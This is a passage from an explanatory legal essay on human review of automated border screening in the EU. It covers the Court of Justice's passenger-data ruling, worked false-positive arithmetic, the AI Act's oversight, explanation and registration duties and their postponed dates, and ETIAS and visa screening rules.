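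In paragraph 123, the Court said that false positives and missed suspects limit the system's suitability but do not make it unsuitable, because screening had already identified some dangerous passengers. Paragraph 124 adds that, given the number of false positives, the system's appropriateness "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people. Under EU law, a measure is proportionate only if it suits its aim and goes no further than strictly necessary. Paragraph 124 concerns suitability, and the Court relied on a series of other limits for strict necessity.

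Several later paragraphs explain what proper verification involves:

- **Grounds for passing a match on (203–204).** Reviewers must look for false positives and for discriminatory results. They must hold a match back unless something in it supports a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime.
- **Rules and records (205–207).** States must give reviewers clear and precise rules, so that practice within a unit is uniform. Each unit needs objective review criteria for judging whether a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes, and whether the processing discriminates. It must also document the automated processing and the human review, so that others can check that both were lawful.
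- **Priority of the human result (208).** The authority that receives a match must take the reviewer's result into account and, "where applicable", prefer it to the software's.
- **Understanding and challenge (210–211).** The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. Officials need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If she does sue, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and so must she, except where State security is under threat.

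Paragraph 180 adds that the units need enough staff and equipment to do this work.

The Court also held that the word "pre-determined" rules out machine-learning systems that can change their assessment process, their criteria or the weight of each criterion without human intervention or review (paragraph 194). It reasoned that if a system is opaque, it might be impossible to learn why it produced a match, which could make the individual review redundant and deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court (paragraph 195).

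The exact reach of this ban is debatable, as Thönnes and his fellow legal scholar Niovi Vavoula note in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023). If engineers train a model on old cases, freeze it, and ask staff to approve it before use, paragraph 194 seems to permit it because the model never changes itself. But if nobody can explain the model's matches, the worry in paragraph 195 applies in full. Kuşkonmaz reads the Court as contrasting rules coded by people with algorithms that learn for themselves. That reading would exclude the frozen model too, and it fits the purpose of the ban better, because a reviewer cannot check the reason for a match if nobody can state it.

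The right to understand also has a gap, because people may not know they were matched. If police question a student for an hour at Brussels airport, she may put it down to bad luck, and she cannot challenge a match she doesn't know about. Thönnes and Vavoula think paragraph 210 of the ruling implies that authorities must notify people about verified matches, but in 2023 neither the Directive nor most national laws expressly required this.

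### A hypothetical: 1,000 targets among 100 million passengers

The earlier example of a hundred fugitives among a million travellers left out the reviewers. This one, also with invented numbers, shows how much work they face and how many mistakes they still miss.

Suppose 100 million passengers fly in a year and 1,000 of them are targets. The software detects 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Reviewers then confirm all the correct matches and 5 per cent of the false ones.

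| | Passengers | Flagged by the software | Passed on after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Everyone else | 99,999,000 | about 100,000 | about 5,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the software's matches are correct. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 16,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. That is a small staff for a continent, so on these assumptions the staff time needed does not justify skimping on review. It is harder to say whether ten minutes with a booking is enough to tell a courier from a student.

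In this example, review keeps about 95,000 innocent people from being passed to the police and raises the share of correct matches from under 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. About five out of six people the unit does pass to the police are still innocent. This resembles the Court's figure only by coincidence, because the Court's figure describes hits before review. Review also cannot catch the 100 targets the software missed, because nobody sees a file the software did not flag.

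The real system flags more people than this imaginary one. At the 2019 rates, 100 million passengers would produce 590,000 hits, and reviewers would refer 110,000 people for further examination. Reviewing each hit for ten minutes would take nearly 100,000 hours.

Thönnes and Vavoula complain that the Court never dealt with this problem, although it came up at the oral hearing. They call very high false-positive rates a "mathematical near-certainty" in a search for so few people, and they doubt that procedural safeguards can make up for this flaw. The Court did tell the units, in paragraph 201, to review their criteria regularly and use experience to reduce false positives. In the example, halving the software's error rate would halve the number of innocent people whom reviewers pass on, but it would still leave more than 50 false hits for every true one.

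### Can review justify an error-prone system?

The Court's answer has much in its favour. An error harms the passenger far less if a reviewer catches it before it reaches the airport. She boards her plane and never learns that someone looked at her booking. The review still intrudes on her privacy, but the intrusion is fairly small. Reviewers also reject four hits in five, which suggests that they use their power and don't simply approve whatever the software produces.

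The Commission's examples are some evidence that PNR screening can catch what other checks miss, although national authorities supplied them to show the value of their own work, and they come without a count of failures. In one example, PNR processing revealed that three children were flying out of Europe alone, with no indication of who would meet them. Officials at the destination checked the person waiting for them, who turned out to be a convicted sex offender.

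*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called it regrettable that the Court had found the Directive compatible with the Charter. A further objection is that human review excuses a bad system. A state can run software that is wrong more than four times in five and defend it by pointing to the staff who correct its errors, and those staff seem more necessary as the software gets worse.

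Paragraph 124 of the ruling sets no limit on false positives, and Thönnes and Vavoula point out that the Court never said how many would make a system disproportionate. Even if reviewers had to reject 99 of every 100 hits, a government could still argue that verification was working properly. A limit would have given states a reason to drop bad criteria, but as it stands they can keep them and rely on staff to reject the false matches.

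Thönnes and Vavoula also doubt that reviewers will reliably catch errors. The Court told states to write clear rules for them but gave little guidance on what the rules should contain, and officials who face thousands of false matches may struggle to consider each one carefully. Reviewers may also be more likely to accept matches that fit their stereotypes, a tendency known as selective adherence. If a reviewer associates Nigerian travellers with drug smuggling, the student's late cash booking may look like confirmation. A second review by a police officer who shares the prejudice will not correct the mistake.

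The Court's argument is much stronger for database hits, where staff can correct most of the software's errors, than for profile hits, where the reviewer has little to add except another opinion. But the Court imposed the same duty of review on both, and the percentages it relied on combine the two. If most of the rejected hits were cases of mistaken identity, the percentages are very weak evidence of how well people review profiles.

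Paragraph 124 of the ruling makes the system's suitability depend on whether verification works. A rejection rate can't establish this, because it shows only how often reviewers rejected matches, not whether they rejected the right ones. A state could check in two ways. Using the records that paragraph 207 requires, an auditor could give a sample of old hits to a second reviewer who did not know the first one's answer. Police could also report which confirmed matches proved useful.

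The ruling's other limits reduce the number of files that anyone searches. Units may screen passenger data only against databases on people or objects that authorities seek or have under alert. States may not keep all passengers' data for more than six months, although the Directive had allowed five years. A court or independent authority must normally approve later searches of the stored data. A state may screen all flights within the EU only if it faces a real terrorist threat, present or foreseeable. Otherwise, it must choose particular routes or airports and justify the choice.

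That last limit does not protect people arriving from outside the Union. The Court accepted that states may screen every passenger on every flight between the EU and the rest of the world, because exempting some of them would defeat the search for unknown suspects. A student flying in from Lagos therefore cannot avoid screening, as a traveller from Paris to Rome might, and depends on the human reviewer to catch a false match.

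### What states have done since

The Commission found that by 2020 all the states bound by the Directive had already written the duty of human review into national law. But four states had not properly adopted the ban on discriminatory criteria, and five had left out the rule that authorities must not discriminate when they act on a match.

The Czech government, which then chaired the Council of the EU, consulted the other member states about the judgment on 16 September 2022, within three months of the ruling, according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*. The European Commission acknowledged that the ruling posed "huge operational challenges" for member states, Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reported.

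Much of the argument was about flights inside the EU. Kuşkonmaz describes discontent among governments, most of which found it technically and organisationally hard to select routes. Cyprus said the proposed filter for choosing flights would itself raise data protection questions. Austria refused to let Europol's annual terrorism report serve as the common measure of a threat, and Belgium wanted a new law. States were also wary of sharing their risk assessments with each other, which makes common criteria harder to develop.

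National courts went further than the EU court. In December 2022 an administrative court in Wiesbaden held that the German federal police had processed passenger data unlawfully, and in October 2023 Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law at issue in the EU case.

EU legislators have since adopted two regulations on advance passenger information, the identity details that airlines take from travel documents. One of them, Regulation 2025/13, covers policing and sets criteria for selecting flights within the EU. Passport data are more reliable than what a customer types into a booking form, so they should help prevent mistaken identity, but they will not help someone who fits a profile.

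The fullest official assessment of compliance is *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Nearly three years after the ruling, the EDPB found that some states had begun to adapt but that there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts". It reissued the statement in July 2026, changing only one footnote.

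The board wants passengers to receive enough information to question the automated processing and the human review that follows. It also takes a stricter view of profiling than the Court spelled out. It says the facts and evidence behind the targeting must be able to support a reasonable suspicion before the software runs, with the reviewer's check as an additional safeguard. That standard would address much of the complaint that human review is used to excuse bad software, because a unit could no longer use a weak profile and leave its staff to sort out the results. A profile that was correct less than 1% of the time would be hard to defend under it.

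Thönnes and Vavoula expect the Court's standards to matter for other screening systems, including the ETIAS travel permit. PNR sharing is still spreading. Nandkeolyar (2026) reports in *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland* that new EU rules on sharing passenger data with Iceland and Switzerland applied from 1 December 2026.

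## The EU AI Act: the power to understand, override and stop a system

The PNR ruling made human review a condition of one kind of screening. The EU AI Act of 2024 covers far more border software. It regulates the software as a product, so its makers must design it so that a person can understand what it does, override its results and switch it off. It does not generally require a person to make the decision.

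The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. At a border the deployer is usually a public agency. Five articles matter most to a migrant: *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 26* on the deployer's duties, *Article 27* on impact assessments, *Article 49* on registration and *Article 86* on explanations. Few of these duties bind border agencies yet. In July 2026 EU legislators postponed most of them to December 2027, and many existing systems have until 2030.

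### Which border systems are high-risk

The strict duties apply only to high-risk systems, which Annex III of the Act identifies by their intended purpose. Point 7 of the annex lists four uses in migration, asylum and border control:

- (a) polygraphs and similar tools;
- (b) assessing the risk a person poses, whether to security, to health or of irregular migration;
- (c) helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints;
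- (d) detecting, recognising or identifying people, other than by verifying travel documents.

The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page classes a risk assessment as high-risk when it concerns a particular person. One example is software that combines a traveller's history, travel patterns and watchlist matches into a score that guards use to decide whom to send for second-line checks. Software that calculates how often travellers on each route overstay is not high-risk as long as it works only with totals, but the whole arrangement becomes high-risk once someone applies those rates to named travellers. A tool that ranks visa applicants by predicted overstay risk, using nationality and similar proxies, is also high-risk. The Act bans such a tool only if it amounts to scoring people's general social behaviour over time and across different settings.

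Whether interview software is high-risk depends on its output. A program that analyses a visa applicant's voice and gives the consular officer an indicator of truthfulness is high-risk. So is one that infers an asylum seeker's region of origin from her speech, as Germany's dialect recognition software does. A program that transcribes the interview or summarises it neutrally can fall outside the high-risk class if it does not assess credibility or make recommendations.

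Lie detectors like iBorderCtrl are therefore lawful under the Act, subject to oversight, even though an officer has no way to check their results.

The same equipment can be high-risk or not, depending on how it is used. A maritime surveillance system is high-risk if it detects people so that patrol boats can intercept them, but not if its alerts go only to rescue coordinators. Checking whether a passport is forged does not count as identification under point 7(d), but a system that does this is high-risk under point 7(c) when the check is a step in deciding on a visa.

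Some of these distinctions look easy to exploit. Suppose software reads licence plates and detects that a car took unusually long between two towns. The software is high-risk if it flags the driver as a migration risk, but not if it flags the car for a technical inspection, even when guards then routinely check the passengers. The Commission says the agency must use such a flag only to manage vehicles, but a passenger at the roadside has no way of knowing whether the agency complies.

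The Commission notes that a rule-based engine may not be an AI system, though it can form part of a high-risk one. Criteria that staff write by hand, which the Court of Justice preferred for passenger data, may therefore fall outside the Act when no AI helps to produce them. An officer who receives flags from such a rule would then have no powers under Article 14, even though a crude rule can flag as many innocent people as one learned from data.

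### Why adding an official does not change the class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot label a system low-risk, and so avoid the strict duties, simply by requiring human involvement (paragraph 71). Only the intended purpose determines the class, and human involvement cannot change that purpose (paragraph 70). Human oversight is one of the duties that come with a high-risk classification. American policy, by contrast, treats human review as a reason for lighter rules.

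The Commission's position is sound. A risk flag affects a traveller before any official decides her case, because it determines which queue she joins and what the officer asks her. If a reviewer's presence took a system out of the high-risk class, an agency that appointed a reviewer would no longer have to train them.

The guidelines are not binding and, as of early December 2026, do not appear to be final. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, would consult until 23 July and planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year.

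Providers do have one way out of the class, which the Commission calls the filter. Under Article 6(3), a system that falls within Annex III is exempt if it poses no significant risk because it does only one of these limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as checking that a visa application is complete;
- improving work that a person has finished, such as correcting the grammar of a written decision;
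- finding patterns in past decisions, for quality reports;
- preparing material for an official's assessment, such as translating an interview transcript.

A system that profiles people, by using their personal data to evaluate them, can never pass the filter. The human's role counts only as evidence that the system's task is that limited. The provider itself judges whether the system passes, and must document its assessment before selling the system or putting it into service. National authorities can ask to see this document.

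The exemption for neutral interview summaries is the most doubtful. Suppose an asylum seeker describes three arrests and the summary mentions two. The summary contains no assessment of her credibility, but a caseworker who compares it with her written statement may see a contradiction. The Commission would refuse the exemption to a system that adds elements missing from the applicant's own statements, but its examples of summaries do not address omissions. Every summary leaves something out, so the software influences which facts the caseworker notices. If the tool is exempt, Article 14 does not oblige its provider to explain how often it omits an important fact.

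Under paragraph 75 of the draft guidelines, several AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so a provider cannot split a risk tool into parts that look harmless. The same applies to AI agents that work together. A preparatory tool linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence the case. A summarising tool whose output was used to produce a credibility score would presumably lose the exemption.

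Much still depends on how the provider describes its product, because the provider defines the intended purpose. A firm may sell software for organising files that caseworkers then start using to judge claims. The agency can then acquire a provider's duties under Article 25 because it has changed the purpose, though someone would first have to notice the change.

### Five powers and one risk flag

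Suppose a Georgian nurse lands in Lisbon to visit her sister. The border officer's screen shows a flag, "irregular migration: high", which software has generated from her travel history and booking. Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the officer do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The officer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults (point a). For this flag, he would need to know what the software predicts, what data it uses and how often it is wrong about people like the nurse. Even the provider may not know the error rate, since refused travellers cannot prove a flag wrong. The officer would probably notice within hours if a faulty update made the software flag every Georgian, but not if the share of Georgians it flagged rose from 4 to 6 per cent.

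Under point (b), the officer must be able to remain aware of automation bias. An hour of training and a warning on the screen might be enough to comply, although it would take experiments to show whether awareness reduces the bias. Point (b) does not oblige the provider or the agency to measure how often officers follow mistaken flags.

The officer must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available (point c). A "high" rating could mean many things. If 2 per cent of all visitors overstay and the software flags people who are three times as likely to overstay as the average visitor, 94 of every 100 flagged travellers will still leave on time. An officer who knows this may ask the nurse one or two questions about her return ticket, while one who sees only a red box may assume that she is probably lying. A good screen would therefore show the figure and the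 main reasons for the flag.

Point (d) allows the officer to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, so he can let the nurse through at once. But Article 14 does not specify when he should, and an agency can discourage overriding without forbidding it. It might require him to write a paragraph about each flag he overrides and nothing about those he follows, or his supervisor might question him about anyone who later overstays. Either practice gives him a good reason to send her to second line. Even if he admits her, he may not have fully reversed the output, because a flag that remains in the system could lead to her being stopped again on her next visit.

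Finally, he must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state (point e). The effect of stopping is easier to see for a factory robot than for risk software at an airport. When the software stops, officers could question everyone, which would cause long queues, or go back to relying on their own suspicions, which may be no fairer. An agency that has not decided in advance what officers should do will be reluctant to let anyone press the button. Article 14 does not specify who should have the button, though a duty manager would be better placed to use it than the officer at the desk.

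The official holds all five powers and can use them without telling the nurse about the flag or asking for her side. He may also never use them. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could argue that a system fails this test if officers always follow its flags. But most of the article concerns what the system's design makes possible, so what an agency actually does depends more on the deployer's duties.

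### What the agency must provide

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This nearly matches the usual test for meaningful human involvement, but it leaves out time. A border agency could train the Lisbon officer well and authorise him to override any flag, yet allow him only forty seconds per passenger. A court might treat time as part of "necessary support", but the agency could reply that Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its resources.

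Article 4 of the Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stronger training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

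Article 26 also contains a duty to stop, which goes further than the stop button. If an agency has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. In the Lisbon example, this duty would arise if the agency's managers found that the software was flagging Georgians for no good reason. They would find this out only through monitoring that compared the flags with what officers learned at second line.

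The agency must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. An asylum appeal can easily take longer. If the agency deleted its logs after six months, an applicant's lawyer might not be able to establish what the caseworker saw on the screen.

Article 27 requires a public body to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe how people will oversee the system, what the body will do if the harm occurs, and how complaints will work. The body then reports the results to the regulator. This requirement comes closer than any other part of the Act to keeping humans in command, because the assessment takes place before the system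 is used to score any traveller.

Article 27 is a modest check on that decision. The agency must describe the oversight but need not produce the evidence Green wanted that the oversight works. Nor must it consult migrants or abandon a system that does badly in the assessment. It may rely on earlier assessments of similar cases, including one by the provider, and since the 2026 amendment it may refer to parts of its data protection assessment or copy them in. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities may demand closer scrutiny before deployment. If that reading is right, a government can require a more serious assessment without new EU legislation.

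### Two officers for a face match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database, as when live cameras scan a border hall for wanted people. An e-gate doesn't count as remote identification because it compares a traveller with her own passport. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a remote identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

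A second check can catch the first reviewer's mistakes, but the word "separately" matters because the second reviewer might otherwise just repeat the first one's answer. Suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches and each officer mistakenly confirms one in ten. A single officer would confirm 100 of them. Two officers whose mistakes were unrelated would both confirm only about 10. If the second officer saw the first one's answer and always agreed with it, they would both confirm 100.

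Article 14(5) exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where that rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

There is a reasonable case for this exception. A small crossing may have only one officer on duty at night, and a traveller who has to wait for a second officer may miss her train. The officer usually has the traveller and her passport in front of him and can take her fingerprints, so a colleague looking at the same two photographs may add little. The officer can still reject the match, because the rest of Article 14 applies. And since the exception depends on a law, an agency cannot drop the second check merely because staff are busy.

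One argument against the exception is that a false match at a border can lead to detention or removal, and the person may have no lawyer and not speak the language. Another is that the exception covers the public bodies with the most reason to use this technology. The Act also sets no test for when two checks are disproportionate, so a government may be tempted to write the exception into law for every crossing.

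Workload is a weaker argument against a second check than it looks. If a border hall handles 20,000 travellers a day and its software wrongly matches one in a thousand, a second officer who spends five minutes on each of the 20 false matches does 100 minutes of extra work. If the software wrongly matches one in a hundred, the extra work rises to nearly 17 hours. The second check is therefore a heavy burden mainly when the software is often wrong, which is also when travellers most need it.

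A narrower exception would have met the practical concerns. One officer could be enough to send a traveller for an ordinary document check, but a second would be required before anyone detained her or refused her entry because of the match. National legislators can still limit the exception in this way.

### Explanations, and their limits

The Act also gives the nurse some rights. Under Article 26(11), an agency that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is doing so. The provision does not specify when or how, so an agency may argue that a general notice in the arrivals hall is enough.

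Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation if the agency bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must then explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the Lisbon officer refuses her entry because of the flag, telling her "you did not meet the entry conditions" would not be enough. She could learn that software had rated her a high risk and that the officer had given weight to the rating.

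If he admits her after an hour of questions, her right to an explanation under Article 86 is less certain. The agency could argue that sending someone to second line is only a procedural step with no significant effect. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it would not cover an asylum seeker whose caseworker relied on a summary from an exempt system. EU or national law may also restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

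A traveller can learn from an explanation what to challenge, but Article 86 does not provide an appeal, and an agency can comply fully with the article without changing the decision.

### The closed register and national security

Under Article 49, providers of high-risk systems and public authorities that deploy them must register in an EU database. A public authority may not use an unregistered system. Most of the database is public, but systems for migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access.

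The entries in that section are also shorter. The civil liberties group Statewatch lists the registration requirements in its *Annex II* and marks those that border systems may leave out. Providers need not describe the data a system uses or its operating logic, and agencies need not enter summaries of their impact assessments. A provider that considers its border tool exempt under the filter must still register it, but need not enter which of the four conditions it relies on, or why. Even the authorities with access to the register will therefore have to ask for the provider's assessment before they can question the exemption.

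The danger of evasion justifies hiding a risk tool's criteria, but it hardly justifies hiding that a country uses the tool, who made it and what it is for. British campaigners could challenge the visa algorithm only because they knew it existed. With a closed register, campaigners have to rely on leaks and lawsuits to learn that such a tool is in use.

Some systems will not be in the register at all. Article 2(3), which the legal archive AGORA reproduces, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act, whatever type of body operates them. A risk tool used to find both terrorists and likely overstayers stays within the Act because it also serves ordinary migration control.

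The exclusion can still affect an ordinary traveller. Suppose a visa office sends an application to the security service, which runs it through its own software and replies "objection". The visa officer receives the result but has no right under Article 14 to understand the system that produced it. He may be formally free to grant the visa, but few officers would do so without knowing the reason for the objection.

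### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Its preamble attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Older systems have even more time to comply.

| What the date covers | Date |
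|---|---|
| The Act's general date of application, which includes Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14, 26 and 27 for new border systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for public authorities that were on the market or in service before December 2027 and whose design has not changed significantly | 2 August 2030 |
| AI components of large EU databases in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

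If a provider follows the standards, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

This is a fair reason to postpone Article 14, since engineers need to know what counts as effective oversight before they design for it. It is a much weaker reason to postpone the agencies' duties, because a border agency doesn't need a technical standard to train its officers, tell travellers that it uses AI or write down whom a system might harm.

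Article 86 was not postponed, but this probably helps nobody yet. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act as a whole applies to high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only once their design changes significantly after that date, though public authorities must comply by 2030 in any case. Every system now in use at a border falls under this rule. If the nurse asked for an explanation today, the agency could reply that the Act does not yet cover its software.

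The latest date concerns the EU's shared databases, which include the Visa Information System, the Eurodac fingerprint database and the ETIAS travel permit system. The 2026 regulation did not change their timetable. According to the European Commission, the Act will apply from 31 December 2030 to AI components in service before 2 August 2027. The Act's requirements count earlier if the EU evaluates one of these databases or amends the law behind it. The databases hold records on millions of non-EU nationals, who have the least political influence over the Act and may wait longest for its protection.

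The rules for older systems also cover new copies of them. According to the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744, a provider that lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a system before the cut-off may keep selling others of the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A border agency could therefore buy risk-scoring software in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and still have until August 2030 to give its officers the powers in Article 14.

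## Travel permits and visas in Europe: automated screening, then a human decision

ETIAS handles travel permits for people who can visit Europe without a visa, such as Brazilians, Britons and Japanese. It is one of the databases that have until the end of 2030 to meet the AI Act, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) already allows software to grant a permit by itself and requires an official to make any refusal.

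Nobody has applied for an ETIAS travel permit yet. In March 2025 EU ministers set the launch for the last quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission (2025). The official website has since dropped that date, as The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* noted, and in August 2026 Euronews ran the headline *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026). Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, thought a launch before 2027 unlikely. The EU first wants to stabilise its Entry/Exit System (EES), which records the faces, fingerprints and travel dates of non-EU visitors. The EES went live in April 2026 and brought software faults and long queues.

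ETIAS therefore has no record of refusals or overrides, so any account of how its officials will behave has to start from the text of the law. A Dutch system that has scored visa applicants since 2015 gives some idea of how such screening works in practice.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a 27-year-old cook from Recife in Brazil wants to spend three weeks with her cousin in Hamburg. She fills in an online form with her passport details, address, education and occupation, and answers questions about criminal convictions, stays in war zones and past orders to leave a country. She also pays a fee, which is €20 according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

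The European Union lists the automated checks in Article 20. The system searches EU, Europol and Interpol databases for problems such as a stolen passport, an arrest warrant, an earlier overstay or a refused visa. It also checks the applicant's answers for a "yes". It compares her details with a watchlist of people whom the authorities suspect of terrorism or other serious crime, or have reasonable grounds to believe will commit it, and with screening rules that flag applicants who resemble groups with a poor record. An applicant who gives a city but no home address also triggers a hit.

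If there is no hit, the system issues the permit automatically (Article 21), and no official sees the file. A hit on a database, the watchlist or a screening rule goes to the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency. Staff there have 12 hours to check whether the applicant's data match whatever triggered the hit (Article 22). If they don't match, the staff delete the hit and the system issues the permit.

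Like the review of passenger data, this check can catch mistaken identity but does little for someone who fits a profile. If the cook triggered a screening rule, the staff can only confirm that she is a 27-year-old cook from Recife. They have no power at this stage to decide that the rule is unreliable in her case.

The file then passes to a national unit, normally in the country that supplied the data behind the hit. No country supplies the data for a screening rule, so the cook's file goes to Germany, where she plans to stay first. The German unit must issue or refuse the permit within 96 hours of her application, unless it asks her for more information.

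The main safeguard is Article 26(6), under which the unit may "in no circumstances" take a decision automatically on the basis of a risk indicator and must assess the risks individually in every case. The official who makes the assessment must record the reasons. Under Article 36, an applicant should receive a permit if there are no "factual indications", or reasonable grounds based on them, that she poses a risk. On the best reading, a match with a screening rule does not by itself justify a refusal. Otherwise, the official could refuse the cook for fitting the profile, and Article 26(6) would have almost no effect.

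The official has limited ways to find out more about her. Under Article 27 he can ask for documents, but he must choose from a predetermined list of requests, and she has ten days to answer. He can interview her only in exceptional circumstances and as a last resort. If the nearest consulate is more than 500 kilometres from her home, the unit must offer her a video interview, but it holds the interview in German or another language it chooses. An applicant with unusual circumstances may therefore never get to explain them to anyone, even though the chance to do so was the main reason, under the dignity argument, for having a human decide.

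The official must refuse a permit if the Schengen Information System lists the passport as stolen or contains an alert to refuse the traveller entry (Article 26(3)). The official must also refuse if another member state supplied the data behind the hit and objects to the permit (Article 28(7)), although a country may still let the traveller into its own territory on humanitarian grounds. These refusals usually involve human judgment, because a person will have made the original alert or objection. But that person may never have seen the application, and the official who signs the refusal has no authority to decide otherwise.

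Europol has less power, because the national unit may issue a permit against Europol's advice as long as the unit justifies the decision. Europol and other states have 60 hours to reply, and the unit treats silence as approval.

### How a statistic about a group becomes a flag on one person

The European Union defines the screening rules in Article 33 as "an algorithm enabling profiling". The rules are based largely on statistics, including unusual rates of overstaying or refused entry in a group of travellers, unusual rates of refused permits, and correlations between what people write on the form and whether they later overstay. States can add their own evidence about security threats and overstaying.

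The European Commission uses this material to specify the risks and must review them at least every six months. The Central Unit then turns each risk into indicators, which may combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and occupation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 200 Brazilian visitors overstays, but 1 in 25 restaurant workers in their twenties from Recife does. The Central Unit writes an indicator for that group, and the cook fits it. The group's rate is eight times the average, yet 24 out of 25 people in it go home on time. Nothing the cook has done caused the flag, and she could avoid it only by moving or changing jobs.

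The regulation forbids indicators based solely on sex or age, and indicators based on information revealing race, ethnic origin, religion, disability or several other characteristics. But it permits nationality and city of residence, and in some places the two together reveal a good deal about a person's ethnic origin. Much will therefore depend on how strictly the Central Unit interprets the word "revealing".

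Refusal rates are particularly risky evidence. Suppose two towns each send 10,000 applications a year, and officials find grounds to refuse 2 per cent of the applications they examine from either town. A screening rule sends every application from the first town to an official, while other hits send only a tenth of those from the second. Officials will refuse 200 people from the first town and 20 from the second. The first town now appears ten times as risky, although its residents are no different, and the figures seem to justify the rule that produced them.

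The Central Unit can avoid this error by comparing refusal rates only among files that officials examined. It could also ask officials to assess a random sample of applications that the system had already granted, mixed with flagged ones and with the flags hidden. Overstay rates are less vulnerable to this error, since the EES should record departures whether or not anyone flagged the traveller. But if a busy airport fails to record a departure, the database may show an overstay that never happened, and the EES could produce many of these because it has had software faults since its launch.

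Two boards advise on the rules. Before it writes, changes or deletes an indicator, the Central Unit must consult the Screening Board, whose members come from the national units, Frontex and Europol. The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board is independent and has five members, including one from the EDPS and one from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. It can read the Central Unit's audits. It also makes recommendations that the Screening Board must consider, and publishes an annual report.

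Neither board can veto an indicator. The Commission and the Central Unit control the screening rules. The Commission specifies the risks, and the Central Unit writes the indicators and also assesses how well they work. An official in Hamburg or Berlin who notices that a rule keeps flagging harmless cooks can issue their permits one by one, but to get rid of the rule, he would have to persuade his country's representative on the Screening Board to raise the matter.

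Legislators foresaw that too many hits could overwhelm staff. Before adding data to the watchlist, a state or Europol must assess how many more applications officials would have to process by hand (Article 35). Article 33 requires screening rules to be "targeted and proportionate" but does not require a similar assessment of workload, even though one broad rule could send officials far more applications than one name on the watchlist. Officials have a 96-hour deadline, so they would then have less time for each application.

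### The same screening for visa applicants

Travellers who need a visa will go through a similar process. The Visa Information System (VIS) stores applications for short-stay visas. EU legislators revised it in 2021 and added risk indicators that mirror those of ETIAS. Karaiskou and Vavoula's *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* examines the two systems together because both combine profiling with automated searches for matching data.

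The VIS will not issue visas automatically. An official examines every application, so a flag affects only how the official reads the file. One advantage over ETIAS is that visa officers also see many applicants whom the software did not flag. ETIAS national units see only applicants with a hit or a worrying answer, and may come to regard applicants in general as suspicious.

The visa applicant is worse off than the ETIAS applicant in another way. Under the EU's Visa Code, reasonable doubt about whether she intends to leave is enough to refuse her, and she has to supply the evidence to remove it. A flag based on her age and home town can easily create such a doubt, even in an official who would never refuse anyone because of the flag alone. An official needs some factual ground to refuse an ETIAS applicant.

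### When a score counts as the decision

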